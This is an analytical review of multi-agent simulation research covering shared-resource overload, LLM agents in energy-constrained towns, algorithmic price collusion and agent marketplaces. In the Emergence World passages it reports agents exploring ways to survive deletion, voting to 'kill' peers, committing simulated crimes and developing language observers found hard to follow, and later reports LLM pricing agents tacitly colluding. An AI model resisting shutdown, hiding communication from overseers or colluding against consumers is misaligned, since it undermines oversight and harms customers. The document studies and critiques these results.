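| Diverse non-learners | Diverse | No | No | In between |
| Diverse learners | Diverse | Yes | No | High |
| Diverse learners in groups | Diverse | Yes | Yes | Below the diverse learners |

Johnson concludes that model diversity and learning increase overload under scarcity, while group formation reduces it. These effects reverse when capacity reaches about half the number of agents. When capacity was above roughly 60% of the number of agents, both populations of diverse learners almost never overloaded the resource, and groups slightly increased overload. In a test with 15 agents, groups lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 6 and raised it by 8.9 points at a capacity of 10.

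This happens because seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. If the two groups take turns, demand is always 3 or 4, so a capacity of 4 is always enough and a capacity of 2 never is.

Among the agents that learned, diverse ones did better than identical ones, which did worst of all. But diverse agents that did not learn did worse than agents that flipped coins.

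### Why scarcity can reverse the effect of diversity

A simpler example, not from Johnson's paper, shows how such a reversal can happen. Ten agents each request a resource with probability 0.5. If they are diverse enough to choose independently, demand is usually close to 5. If they are identical and always choose alike, demand is either 0 or 10.

| Capacity | Overload with independent agents | Overload with agents that all choose alike |
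|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 50% |
| 7 | 5.5% | 50% |

At a capacity of 2, the average demand of 5 is too high, and only a large swing can bring it within the limit. Identical agents produce such a swing half the time, when their demand falls to zero. At a capacity of 7, average demand is within the limit and swings only do harm. A lower overload rate doesn't mean that identical agents use the resource better, because at either capacity they either overload it or leave it empty, and so never use it successfully.

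The example matches Johnson's results in one respect. Agents in his groups kept average demand at around 3 or 4 out of 7, which was too much when capacity was low and left room to spare when it was high. But he explains overload under scarcity differently, attributing it to large swings in demand, which groups limit because no more than three or four agents move together. His identical learners could move in blocks of up to seven and did worst, whereas the herd in the example does better than independent agents at a capacity of 2. Larger swings tend to increase overload only when average demand is near or below capacity.

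Johnson's best performers are coin-flippers that decide independently, so they do not behave like a herd either. Johnson sets each one's probability of trying at the capacity, C, divided by the number of agents, so that average demand equals capacity. This gives the coin-flippers information that no agent is supposed to have. At that probability, seven of them would overload a capacity of 1 in 26% of rounds. The diverse learners in groups did so in 91.5% of rounds, about as often as seven agents that each tried half the time would (93.8%). Much of the difference may therefore come from building the capacity into the baseline, and little from the agents' simplicity.

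This matters for Johnson's advice that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run "identical cheap firmware". For the advice to work, someone has to program each car to try to charge with probability 2/7, and by the same calculation the stations would still be overloaded in 32% of rounds. Johnson assumes that the devices cannot rely on a central coordinator, but if one were available, a queue would prevent the overloads.

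Johnson also reports that some individuals benefit while the system fails. At a capacity of 1, grouped agents that followed the forecast won 84.2% of rounds. But when demand exceeds capacity, only agents that hold back can win. This happened in 91.5% of rounds, so these agents must have won mostly by staying away rather than by getting the resource.

Johnson wrote the grouping rule into the program and leaves open whether real devices would form groups on their own. He argues that small models are realistic for devices that work without a reliable connection. He cites his work with Dhwanil Mori as evidence that larger models do no better. In that work, GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed worse in the same game.

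### Five services on one server

Agents can also overload a resource when they know its limit. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that provide image, text, video, code and voice services from a single server. The server can supply 20 teraflops of computing power per round, and each agent requests between 2 and 8. If the requests add up to 20 or less, every agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise the server multiplies each request by

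(20 / total requests)²

If all five agents request 4, the server grants each request in full. If all five request 8, the total is 40 and the server grants only a quarter of each request, so each agent gets 2. If one agent requests 8 and the other four request 4, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. Under this formula, an agent maximizing only its own share in the current round should request 8 whatever the others do.

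This temptation depends on the size of the penalty. If the server used the fifth power instead of the square, an agent could not gain by asking for more than 4 when the others asked for 4.

Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. The first told agents to prioritize the quality of their own work over avoiding cuts, the second reversed that order, and the third stated both goals without ranking them. After each round, the agents received a report on allocations and cuts. The server was less overloaded under the second and third prompts than under the first, but no prompt eliminated the cuts. Some agents never lowered their requests and left others to lower theirs.

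Each prompt had only three repetitions of five rounds, so the exact differences between prompts are uncertain. The result for the first prompt is unsurprising, because the rule rewards over-asking. The more informative result is that agents told to put the shared limit first still exceeded it, although an equal split of 4 each was available. Huang and colleagues conclude that such systems may need hard limits or a coordination mechanism as well as better prompts.

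### When computation costs energy

In these two experiments, an agent that does badly can try again in the next round. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a small economy in which agents that run out of energy shut down. Five LLM agents start with a fixed reserve and pay for every token, or fragment of text, that they generate:

cost = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size)

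A model's size is roughly its number of parameters in billions. A model of size 4 uses about 120 units of energy to generate 4,000 tokens, and a model of size 9 uses about 180. Agents earn 200, 500 or 800 units for correctly answering an exam question, with harder questions earning more. If several agents solve the same question, they split the reward. Before each round, agents can recommend actions to one another. An agent that has shut down can restart only if another agent donates energy to it.

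Hansen and colleagues ran each setting five times for 30 rounds. When each agent was prompted to maximise its own energy, the three smaller models stayed active throughout every run, while the two larger ones always shut down, after an average of 14.0 and 5.2 rounds. When the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, the smaller models donated to restart the larger ones, and two of the smaller models sometimes shut down themselves. The five agents' averages add up to 112 active rounds out of a possible 150, compared with 109 under the selfish goal, so the donations added very little activity. No agent earned as much from jobs as it spent.

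The larger models failed partly because of the price formula. When Hansen and colleagues removed the charge for size, which also made tokens cheaper for the small models, no agent shut down in any run. The larger models still generated the most text.

The researchers then halved the number of questions available per round from 12 to 6, leaving the rewards unchanged. They expected the agents to struggle, but under the selfish goal the three smaller models again stayed active in every round and earned more than they spent. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a shorter list made it easier to choose. A simpler explanation is that six questions are enough for five agents that each take at most one per round, so two or three questions would have been a harder test. Collisions over the same question did increase, from an average of 12.8 per run to 17.2.

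Agents rarely tried to harm one another directly. In a version where an agent could pay 10 units to make a question worthless, only one model did so, four times across all runs. Sabotage also used up the agent's turn, so it could earn nothing that round. Under the selfish goal, agents were more likely to recommend the same question to several others while avoiding it themselves, which would force the others to share the reward.

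### Emergence World

Emergence AI, a US company that, according to Verdict, builds autonomous agents and systems to coordinate them for businesses, has run longer experiments in a richer setting. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's platform as a simulated town with more than 40 locations, live news and weather, and over 120 tools. Agents must keep earning energy to survive. At the town hall they can propose new rules, share out resources or remove an agent, and a proposal passes with 70% of the vote. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the tools include punching and arson.

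The first experiment, published in May 2026, had five worlds with ten agents each. The roles and starting conditions were the same, and each world was meant to last 15 days. Four of the worlds used a single language model, and the fifth used a mixture. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* gives these results:

| Model | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
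| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes were still rising at the end |
| Mixture | 352 | Crimes levelled off when seven agents died |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The world ended after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All agents died within seven days |

The crime totals are hard to compare because the worlds lasted different lengths of time. Gemini's world had more than three times as many crimes as Grok's, but both averaged about 46 a day. A low crime count wasn't necessarily a sign of success. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, but they died because they didn't do what was needed to survive. In Claude's world, the agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, which Emergence AI itself describes as a rubber-stamp dynamic.

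According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers believe the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct traits and behaviours. Time can't be the whole explanation, since Grok's agents committed 183 crimes in about four days and Claude's committed none in 15. But in the mixed world, agents running on Claude did commit crimes. Emergence AI takes this as a sign that an agent's safety depends on the agents around it. This is plausible, and tests of single agents would miss such an effect. The company says it does not present its observations as causal claims about the models.

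Emergence World 2 followed in September 2026, with seven worlds over 16 days and the addition of unexpected events, including phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports the company's findings that agents accepted false information from others without checking it, voted to "kill" another agent, and developed a language that human observers found hard to follow. When they believed that people might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive deletion. Barkley names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok among the systems involved, but does not give the number of runs or separate results for each model.

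Emergence AI says it ran each configuration of the first experiment "several times" and that the broad behaviour of each world was consistent. The published figures come from "one representative run", and the company does not say in its account how many runs it did, how it chose this one or how much the others differed. In *Emergence World*, the newsletter writer aigovernancelead praised the detailed records and public replays but pointed to the small populations, engineered tools and incentives, the role of chance and the lack of an independent audit.

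### Why one run is not enough

Suppose the choice of model made no difference, and every world had a 50% chance of collapsing. If an experiment ran four worlds once each, there would still be an 87.5% chance that some would collapse and others survive, which would look like a difference between models.

More runs would help separate a model's tendency from chance. If a model's world had a 50% chance of surviving each run, it would survive five in a row only about 3% of the time. Counting individual agents or crimes doesn't make up for having few runs, because agents in the same world react to one another. One early theft could set off reprisals that add hundreds of crimes to the total.

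Results can vary widely by chance, even with the same model and rules. In the Energy Society's selfish setting, the model of size 8 stayed active for an average of 14.0 rounds, with a standard deviation of 9.5 across five runs. With half as many questions, it averaged 9.2 rounds, with a standard deviation of 5.5. If each setting had been run only once, the model could easily have appeared to last longer when questions were scarce.

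Repeating a simulation can also show that a difference is real. Huang and colleagues ran a warehouse simulation ten times with each of two models. A packing agent lost points while it waited for items, but it could break its assigned role and fetch them itself. The agent broke its role in nine of ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none with GPT-4o-mini, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce.

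Models may well differ in Emergence World too, as they did in the simulated town of 100 agents. Emergence AI says that repeated runs were consistent, which is some evidence for the ranking, but readers need the results of every run to judge how reliable it is. Outsiders can use the prompts, logs and configurations the company has released to repeat the experiment. They would also have to control the live news and weather, which the platform lets them switch off.

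### Twenty-four worlds with elected leaders

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran 24 simulated worlds and counted each as a single observation. Each world lasts up to 25 days and has six identical LLM agents, running on either GPT or DeepSeek models. Agents start with 38 units of energy, lose 3 a day and another 0.08 for each call to the language model, and drop out when they reach zero. The only source of new energy is three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents can talk, transfer energy and elect a leader, but the prompts contain no instructions to trade, cooperate or keep promises.

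The main comparison used 12 worlds. In six, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles. In the other six, the agents held the same elections, but the program assigned the puzzles at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for the puzzles assigned so far and one for current energy. A Gini coefficient is zero when everyone has the same amount and rises towards one as a single agent comes to hold everything.

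Inequality was 0.085 higher when the leader controlled the work. The difference appeared with both GPT and DeepSeek, and the p-value of 0.025 exactly met the threshold that Zhang and Shang had set in advance. Most of the increase was in energy, where the Gini coefficient rose by 0.149, compared with 0.020 for puzzle assignments. Leaders also gave themselves more of the work. But access to work was more regular in worlds with a powerful leader. They had about 2.7 fewer days on which work went unassigned, and the longest period any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter.

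Across the 12 worlds, agents transferred energy 86 times, often to save another agent from running out. In two of the worlds, however, they made no transfers, despite having the same tools. Zhang and Shang also ran one world without puzzles, saw no transfers and suggested that agents need productive work before they start to trade. That single run is weak evidence for their suggestion, since about one in six worlds with puzzles had no transfers either.

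Zhang and Shang ran further groups of four worlds to test what drives the agents' behaviour. In one group, they removed the instruction to survive from the prompt but kept the energy rules. Rescue transfers hardly changed, and all the agents still ran out of energy. In another, they kept the prompt but made running out of energy have no effect, and transfers fell to 1, from 41 in the matching worlds. Agents still competed for the work that earned energy, contesting 89 elections and making 36 promises of access to puzzles, partly because these worlds lasted the full 25 days.

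## Pricing simulations and the evidence on collusion

In the shared-resource experiments, agents did better as a group when each limited its use of the resource. Sellers also gain as a group when they avoid undercutting each other, but their customers pay more. Economists have therefore asked whether pricing programs would learn to keep prices high without being told to cooperate. Most of this research uses markets with two sellers, and much of it builds on one experiment with Q-learning agents.

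### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning agents set prices in the same market over and over. In each round both sellers post a price at the same moment, customers respond, and each seller earns its margin times its sales. The programs cannot exchange messages. Their products differ slightly, so a cheaper seller wins many of its rival's customers but not all of them. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

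e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 2 stands for the quality of each product, the 0.25 for how different the products are, and the final 1 for the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs the seller 1.

Because two sellers always have some influence on prices, the competitive benchmark in these studies is the Bertrand-Nash equilibrium, the pair of prices at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. At this equilibrium, each seller in this market charges about 1.47 and earns about 0.22 per round. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn about 0.34 per round on each.

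Each program chooses among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The situation it responds to is the pair of prices from the previous round. There are 225 such pairs, so its table has 3,375 entries. After each round the program updates one entry:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

- *s* is the situation the program faced, and *p* is the price it chose.
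- *Q(s, p)* is its estimate of what that choice is worth, including later profits.
- *π* is the profit it has just earned.
- *s′* is the situation that follows, and *max Q(s′, p′)* is the highest entry in that row of the table, which belongs to the best price p′ the program could choose next.
- *δ*, the discount factor, is the weight of next round's profit relative to this round's. It was 0.95 in the main experiment.
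- *α*, the learning rate, is the weight of new experience relative to the old estimate. It was 0.15.

Suppose an entry is 5.00, the seller earns 0.30, and the highest entry in the next row is 5.20. The new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04. Q-learning is slow because each update changes only one of the 3,375 entries.

A program also has to try prices that look unattractive to fill its table. In round t it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), where β is 0.000004. After 100,000 rounds it still prices at random 67% of the time, and after a million rounds less than 2% of the time. Calvano and colleagues ended a session once neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

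### The profit index

Researchers score these markets with an index that places the sellers' profit between competition and monopoly:

(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If sellers earn 17 in a market where competition would give them 10 and monopoly 20, the index is 7/10, or 0.7.

Calvano and colleagues tried 100 learning rates in combination with 100 rates of exploration. The index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, and prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's. They then changed the market while keeping one pair of learning settings:

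| Market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, one with half the other's costs | 0.76 |
| Two sellers, unpredictable demand | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |

Low values of the index are hard to interpret. None of the 15 prices available to sellers exactly equals the competitive price, and sellers that both choose the nearest price above it score about 0.12. Most of the available prices are above the competitive price, so sellers can also score well without learning anything. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) puts the benchmark for uniform pricing at 0.40.

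### Telling collusion from high prices

A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive benchmark, whatever the reason. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by reward and punishment, where each seller keeps its price up because a cut would lead the other to charge less for a while. Sellers can also charge too much by mistake. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. Firms with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than the others did. They could not punish a rival, so their high prices probably came from a failure to learn.

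To separate the two, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then made one seller cut its price to the level that would earn it the most in a single round. After that, they let both programs follow the rules they had learned. The other seller cut its price in response. Both then raised their prices step by step, usually returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that cut first ended up worse off.

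Under the demand formula, one round of low prices loses a seller more than it gained by undercutting its rival. If both sellers charge 1.78, each earns about 0.32 per round. A seller that cuts its price to about 1.60 earns 0.36 in that round, a gain of about 0.04. In the next round, the other seller cuts its price to about 1.54 on average. When both prices are near that level, each seller earns only 0.25, about 0.07 less than before the first cut.

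Two further tests support this interpretation, because the same kind of program priced close to competitively when punishment carried little weight or was impossible. When the discount factor was only 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, the index fell to 0.16. Programs without memory, which cannot punish a price cut, scored only slightly above what the coarse price menu alone would produce.

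Frick found the opposite case, high prices without punishment. One algorithm he tried, proximal policy optimisation, exceeded an index of 0.80 within about 5,000 rounds, but it charged high prices whatever its rival did, so a competitor could undercut it and keep the gain. It would look about as collusive as Calvano's programs if judged by the index alone.

### Trained programs that meet unfamiliar rivals

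Calvano and colleagues measured prices between programs that had trained against each other. A real firm would probably train its software in private first, because hundreds of thousands of rounds of partly random pricing in the market would be expensive. Its software would then face a competitor's software that had trained separately.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated this situation. They trained pairs of Q-learning agents in a market modelled on Calvano's, then matched agents from different training runs that differed only in their random numbers. During training, the index was between 0.70 and 0.87. With new rivals, profits fell to about the competitive level on average and stayed there however long the market ran. When the new rival's costs also differed from the old one's, the index was 72% lower on average than in training.

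This happens because two pairs of sellers may settle on the same high price but punish price cuts in different ways. Each seller has learned to respond to unusual prices in a way that leads back to the high price with its own partner, but may not with a stranger. Computer scientists call this overfitting, meaning that a program does well in the conditions it trained in but not in new ones.

High prices did return when the re-matched sellers kept learning, even without random exploration. Eschenbaum and colleagues consider this unlikely to help a real firm, because it again took a very large number of rounds. They also found a design that kept prices high when programs faced rivals they had not trained with, at least in markets where costs were relatively high. Each program was given its own last price but not its rival's, so it had to learn a simpler rule. The researchers conclude that authorities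 should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their pricing software.

Eschenbaum and colleagues call this outcome robust collusion, but it does not fit the stricter definition. Once learning has stopped, a program whose only input is its own past price cannot react to a competitor's price cut, so it may keep prices high but cannot punish the competitor.

### Exploration and the speed of learning

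Calvano's results only partly support another objection, that learning programs charge too much because they explore too little, as work cited by Hadfield and Koh suggests. With limited exploration, the programs more often failed to choose the best response to their rival. But the index tended to be highest when they explored extensively and learned slowly, and it fell only when these settings became extreme. Exploration does have to fade eventually because, as Frick notes, a program cannot learn to collude with a rival that still prices at random and so does not punish price cuts.

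The information a program uses seems to matter more than how often it experiments. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied programs that use economic reasoning to estimate, after each round, what every other price would have earned, which lets them update many estimates at once. According to Frick, this greatly speeds up learning, and prices typically converge to the competitive level. Asker and colleagues compared these programs with ones that update one estimate at a time. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply that the programs in this second group explored mechanically rather than at random, and that with random exploration such programs do learn genuine collusion. Both findings can be true because they concern different learning rules. Knowing that a program learns is therefore not enough to tell whether it will collude.

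Slow learning is a more serious problem for Calvano's result. With settings in the middle of the tested range, the algorithms took about 850,000 rounds to learn. If sellers change prices once an hour, that is about 97 years, whereas margins at German petrol stations with pricing software rose within a couple of years.

Frick tried to shorten this learning time by using a newer method, soft actor-critic, in the same market. It replaces the table with two neural networks, one that estimates how much each price is worth and one that turns these estimates into a pricing rule. Each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices, and the program experiments most where it is least certain. Frick ran the market 100 times, for 50,000 rounds each, or about six years of hourly prices.

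The average index was only about 0.30, with individual runs between 0.10 and 0.60. In 36% of tests, a forced price cut was unprofitable. That share was higher, at 41%, after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, so it can't be read as a rate of collusion. The test is informative only where prices are high, because a seller already charging the competitive price has nothing to gain from moving to its best price for a single round and can pass without any punishment from its rival.

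The sellers' behavior after a price cut provides better evidence. In the runs that passed the test at the end, prices fell for a round and then gradually recovered. Frick shows that some programs can learn to punish price cuts in about a seventeenth of the time Calvano's needed. He doesn't show that they do so reliably, or that they would in a market with changing demand, unequal firms or new competitors. He also leaves open whether they would collude with a rival that had trained separately, which Q-learning programs failed to do.

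### Language models as sellers

Firms may not use Q-learning at all. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about the software firms use, and they chose Q-learning partly because it is popular among computer scientists and has few settings to choose. But Q-learning needs long and costly training, and it can be easy for competitors to exploit. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, point out that LLM agents avoid these problems because they are already trained and can handle many different situations.

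Fish and colleagues used the same market as Calvano but gave each seller an LLM agent running on GPT-4, a model from 2023. In each of 300 rounds, the prompt contained the seller's costs, the results of the last 100 rounds, and the plans and insights the agent had written in the previous round. The researchers instructed the agent to maximise profit in the long run, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a computer program.

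One pricing experiment compared two prompts that differed in only a few lines, with 21 runs for each. One prompt repeated that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to try risky or aggressive prices too, and reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The profit-focused prompt led to substantially higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly level, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents with this prompt also said that a lower price would sell more, so the other prompt's reminder about sales added no new information.

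This is difficult for regulators because a firm could try several harmless-looking prompts and keep the one that earns the most, without mentioning its competitors' prices.

Fish and colleagues looked for the reasons for the high prices in the agents' written plans and in the sequence of prices. Agents with the profit-focused prompt wrote more often that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether such statements affected prices, the researchers reset the simulation to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and resumed the run. The agent then set a substantially higher price than it had before. The price sequences showed that, on average, agents lowered their price after a competitor's cut and raised it after a competitor's increase, and that the response faded over several rounds.

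A scheme of reward and punishment would produce this pattern, and the replacement experiment shows that the written plans influence prices. But neither analysis measures whether a price cut would have been profitable, so the evidence of collusion in the strict sense is less direct than Calvano's. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion more broadly, as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without humans designing them to do so.

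The GPT-4 runs date from December 2023 and January 2024, so the exact prices are now mainly of historical interest. Fish and colleagues have since repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and report that the findings still hold. They also hold when demand is noisy or unequal and when the two firms use different pricing agents. The effect's speed is perhaps more important than its size, since 300 rounds take less than two weeks if prices change hourly.

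### Sellers with different aims, data and software

In most of these experiments, the two sellers are nearly identical. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when they differ, starting with a simple model in which sellers vary in patience and access to data.

Suppose each seller earns 20 per round while both keep the price high, and 10 at competitive prices. A seller that undercuts the other earns 25 for one round, after which both charge the competitive price for good. Keeping the price high pays if the seller's discount factor is at least

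(25 − 20) / (25 − 10) = 1/3

Both sellers have to meet this condition, so one impatient seller is enough to prevent collusion. Now suppose the other seller notices a price cut only with probability ρ. The threshold becomes

(25 − 20) / [(25 − 20) + ρ × (20 − 10)]

If the other seller notices every price cut, the threshold is still 1/3. If it notices one in ten, the threshold rises to 0.83, because cheating usually goes unpunished.

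Keppo and colleagues then ran experiments in Calvano's market with LLM agents based on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. Each agent's prompt stated a discount factor of either 0.95, for a patient seller, or 0, for an impatient seller that should care only about the current round. Each setting had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds.

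| Sellers | Average price | Difference from 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two impatient LLM agents | 1.47 | About 0% |
| Two patient LLM agents | 1.80 | +22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | +10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | 1.58 | +7% |
| LLM agent and Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 1.51 | +2% |
| LLM agent and Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58 | +8% |
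| Models of 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | +21% |
| Three patient LLM agents | 2.00 | +36% |
| Four patient LLM agents | 1.63 | +11% |
| Five patient LLM agents | 1.51 | +3% |

Differences between the agents in patience, data and type of algorithm all lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model held its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually moved its price towards the larger model's. When an LLM was paired with a Q-learning agent, their prices never settled. The Q-learning agents had trained against other Q-learning agents, so their failure to keep prices high with a new kind of rival resembles what Eschenbaum and colleagues found.

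Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. That benchmark is too high for three or more sellers, because more sellers compete harder. Under the same demand formula, the competitive price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers and 1.31 with five. The three agents charged 2.00, exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge. Prices fell once there were more than three sellers, but the five agents, which Keppo and colleagues describe as failing to collude, still charged about 15% more than the competitive price for five sellers.

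Keppo and colleagues look for collusion by checking whether prices are stable and high, but this doesn't rule out other explanations. In one run with unequal patience, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. If a rival charges 1.65, a seller maximizing only its current profit should charge about 1.55, which is still above the competitive price of 1.47. The patient seller can therefore pull prices up just by keeping its own price high, without threatening to punish anyone. In a run with unequal data, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60, and the other undercut it at 1.55.

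A smaller experiment with GPT-5-mini, a closed model from 2025, raises a bigger problem. Keppo and colleagues ran each setting five times and conclude that differences between sellers again weaken collusion, because prices were lower. Calculating the profit each seller would earn if both charged the average price gives another picture:

| GPT-5-mini sellers | Average price | Difference from 1.47 | Profit index at that price |
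|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 2.31 | +57% | 0.14 |
| One patient, one impatient | 2.00 | +36% | 0.96 |
| Unequal access to data | 2.09 | +42% | 0.83 |

The two patient agents priced so far above the monopoly price of 1.92 that they lost most of their customers and earned little more than competitive sellers would. If they were colluding, they did it badly. Making the sellers different lowered the price but raised their profits close to a monopolist's. The impatient pairs priced too low, at 1.05, barely above cost. LLM traders also miss competitive prices in simulated marketplaces, so error is a plausible explanation. A price above the benchmark may harm customers whether it comes from error or collusion, but it does not show that the sellers have learned to cooperate.

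### Why the distinction matters in competition law

According to Calvano and colleagues, antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements between competitors. It may therefore miss tacit collusion, such as two programs keeping prices high by punishing price cuts without exchanging a message. Forcing one program to cut its price can reveal the punishment, but it can't show that anyone agreed to it. In *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) warn that programs could adopt collusive rules without their owners' knowledge, and call on computer scientists, economists and lawyers to work out a change in policy.

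Keppo and colleagues argue that a high price matters more than the reasons for it, because the price is what harms consumers. This is a good reason to monitor prices, but the right remedy still depends on the cause. If a firm's software overcharges by mistake, a competitor can undercut it, and the firm has a reason to replace the software because it is losing money. If punishment for price cuts keeps the price high, each firm does best by leaving its software alone, and the high price can last. An authority would penalise firms for bad software if it treated every high price as collusion, but if it waited for proof of an agreement, it would miss programs that had learned to collude without one.

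Some remedies the experiments suggest would be hard to apply. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell to 1.04. At that price a seller earns about a tenth of what it would under ordinary competition, so no firm would willingly use such a prompt, and they doubt that an authority could check whether firms were using it. They also see support for restricting the data competitors share, as the US Department of Justice did in its settlement with RealPage over software that used competitors' nonpublic information. The support is indirect, because their experiment hid the prices a rival had actually charged, and anyone can look those up in many retail markets.

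Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, says firms are still responsible for understanding their software: "'The model did it' is not compliance." Investigators could test pricing software in a way they cannot test human managers, by copying the programs, forcing a price cut and watching the response, as researchers do. But they would need the software of all the main competitors. Eschenbaum's re-matched sellers show that a program can keep prices high with the rival it learned alongside but price competitively against an unfamiliar one, so a test against substitute software could clear a program that colludes in its own market.

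## Marketplaces populated by language-model agents

In the pricing experiments, a formula replaces the customers and calculates sales from prices. Real customers search, ask questions and compare offers, and companies already provide agents that do some of this for them. Researchers have therefore built markets in which language models act for buyers as well as sellers. In other simulated markets, sellers must also buy stock, pay bills and stay solvent.

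### Buying and selling through agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built and released as open-source software. An assistant agent shops for each customer, and a service agent responds to inquiries for each business. In the larger version, 100 customers choose among 300 Mexican restaurants or 300 contractors, all invented.

To make a purchase, the assistant agent searches a catalogue, which returns names and short descriptions of businesses. It then messages the businesses it picks to ask about prices and amenities, such as outdoor seating. A service agent can reply in text or send an order proposal, which lists items, quantities and prices. The assistant agent accepts a proposal by paying for it. Replies arrive one at a time, so the assistant agent can pay for the first offer before seeing any others.

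Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities. Bansal and colleagues score a purchase by the customer's utility:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer wanted and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $11 on average, a restaurant that has everything and charges $10 gives a utility of $22 − $10 = $12. A restaurant that charges $9 but lacks the outdoor seating the customer wanted gives $0 − $9 = −$9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases.

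When the program gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, the leading models came close to the highest possible welfare. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, but most proprietary models still beat a simple rule that picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores amenities.

When the list of search results grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, but its customers' welfare still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350, according to *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary on Microsoft's research site. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the agent's working memory and make it more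 likely that a poor offer arrives early.

### Fast offers and false claims

A poor offer that arrives early does harm because the agents tended to accept the first offer they received. With three offers on the way, a buyer with no preference for speed would choose the first about a third of the time. The agents chose it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report that agents chose the first offer 10 to 30 times as often as the third, although GPT-4.1 chose it only 4.5 times as often when buying from contractors (60% against 13.3%).

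These ratios are less exact than they look. Microsoft's listed rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first restaurant offer 93.3% of the time and the third 6.7%, presumably 14 purchases of the first and one of the third. A single different choice would have lowered that ratio from 14 to 6.5. Still, 14 first choices out of 15 are very unlikely to be due to chance.

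In such a market, a business gains more from answering quickly than from improving its offer. A platform could remove the reward for speed by releasing all offers together, but some agents might then favour offers in a particular position on the list. When three identical restaurants appeared in its search results, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the third 57.1% of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no such preference.

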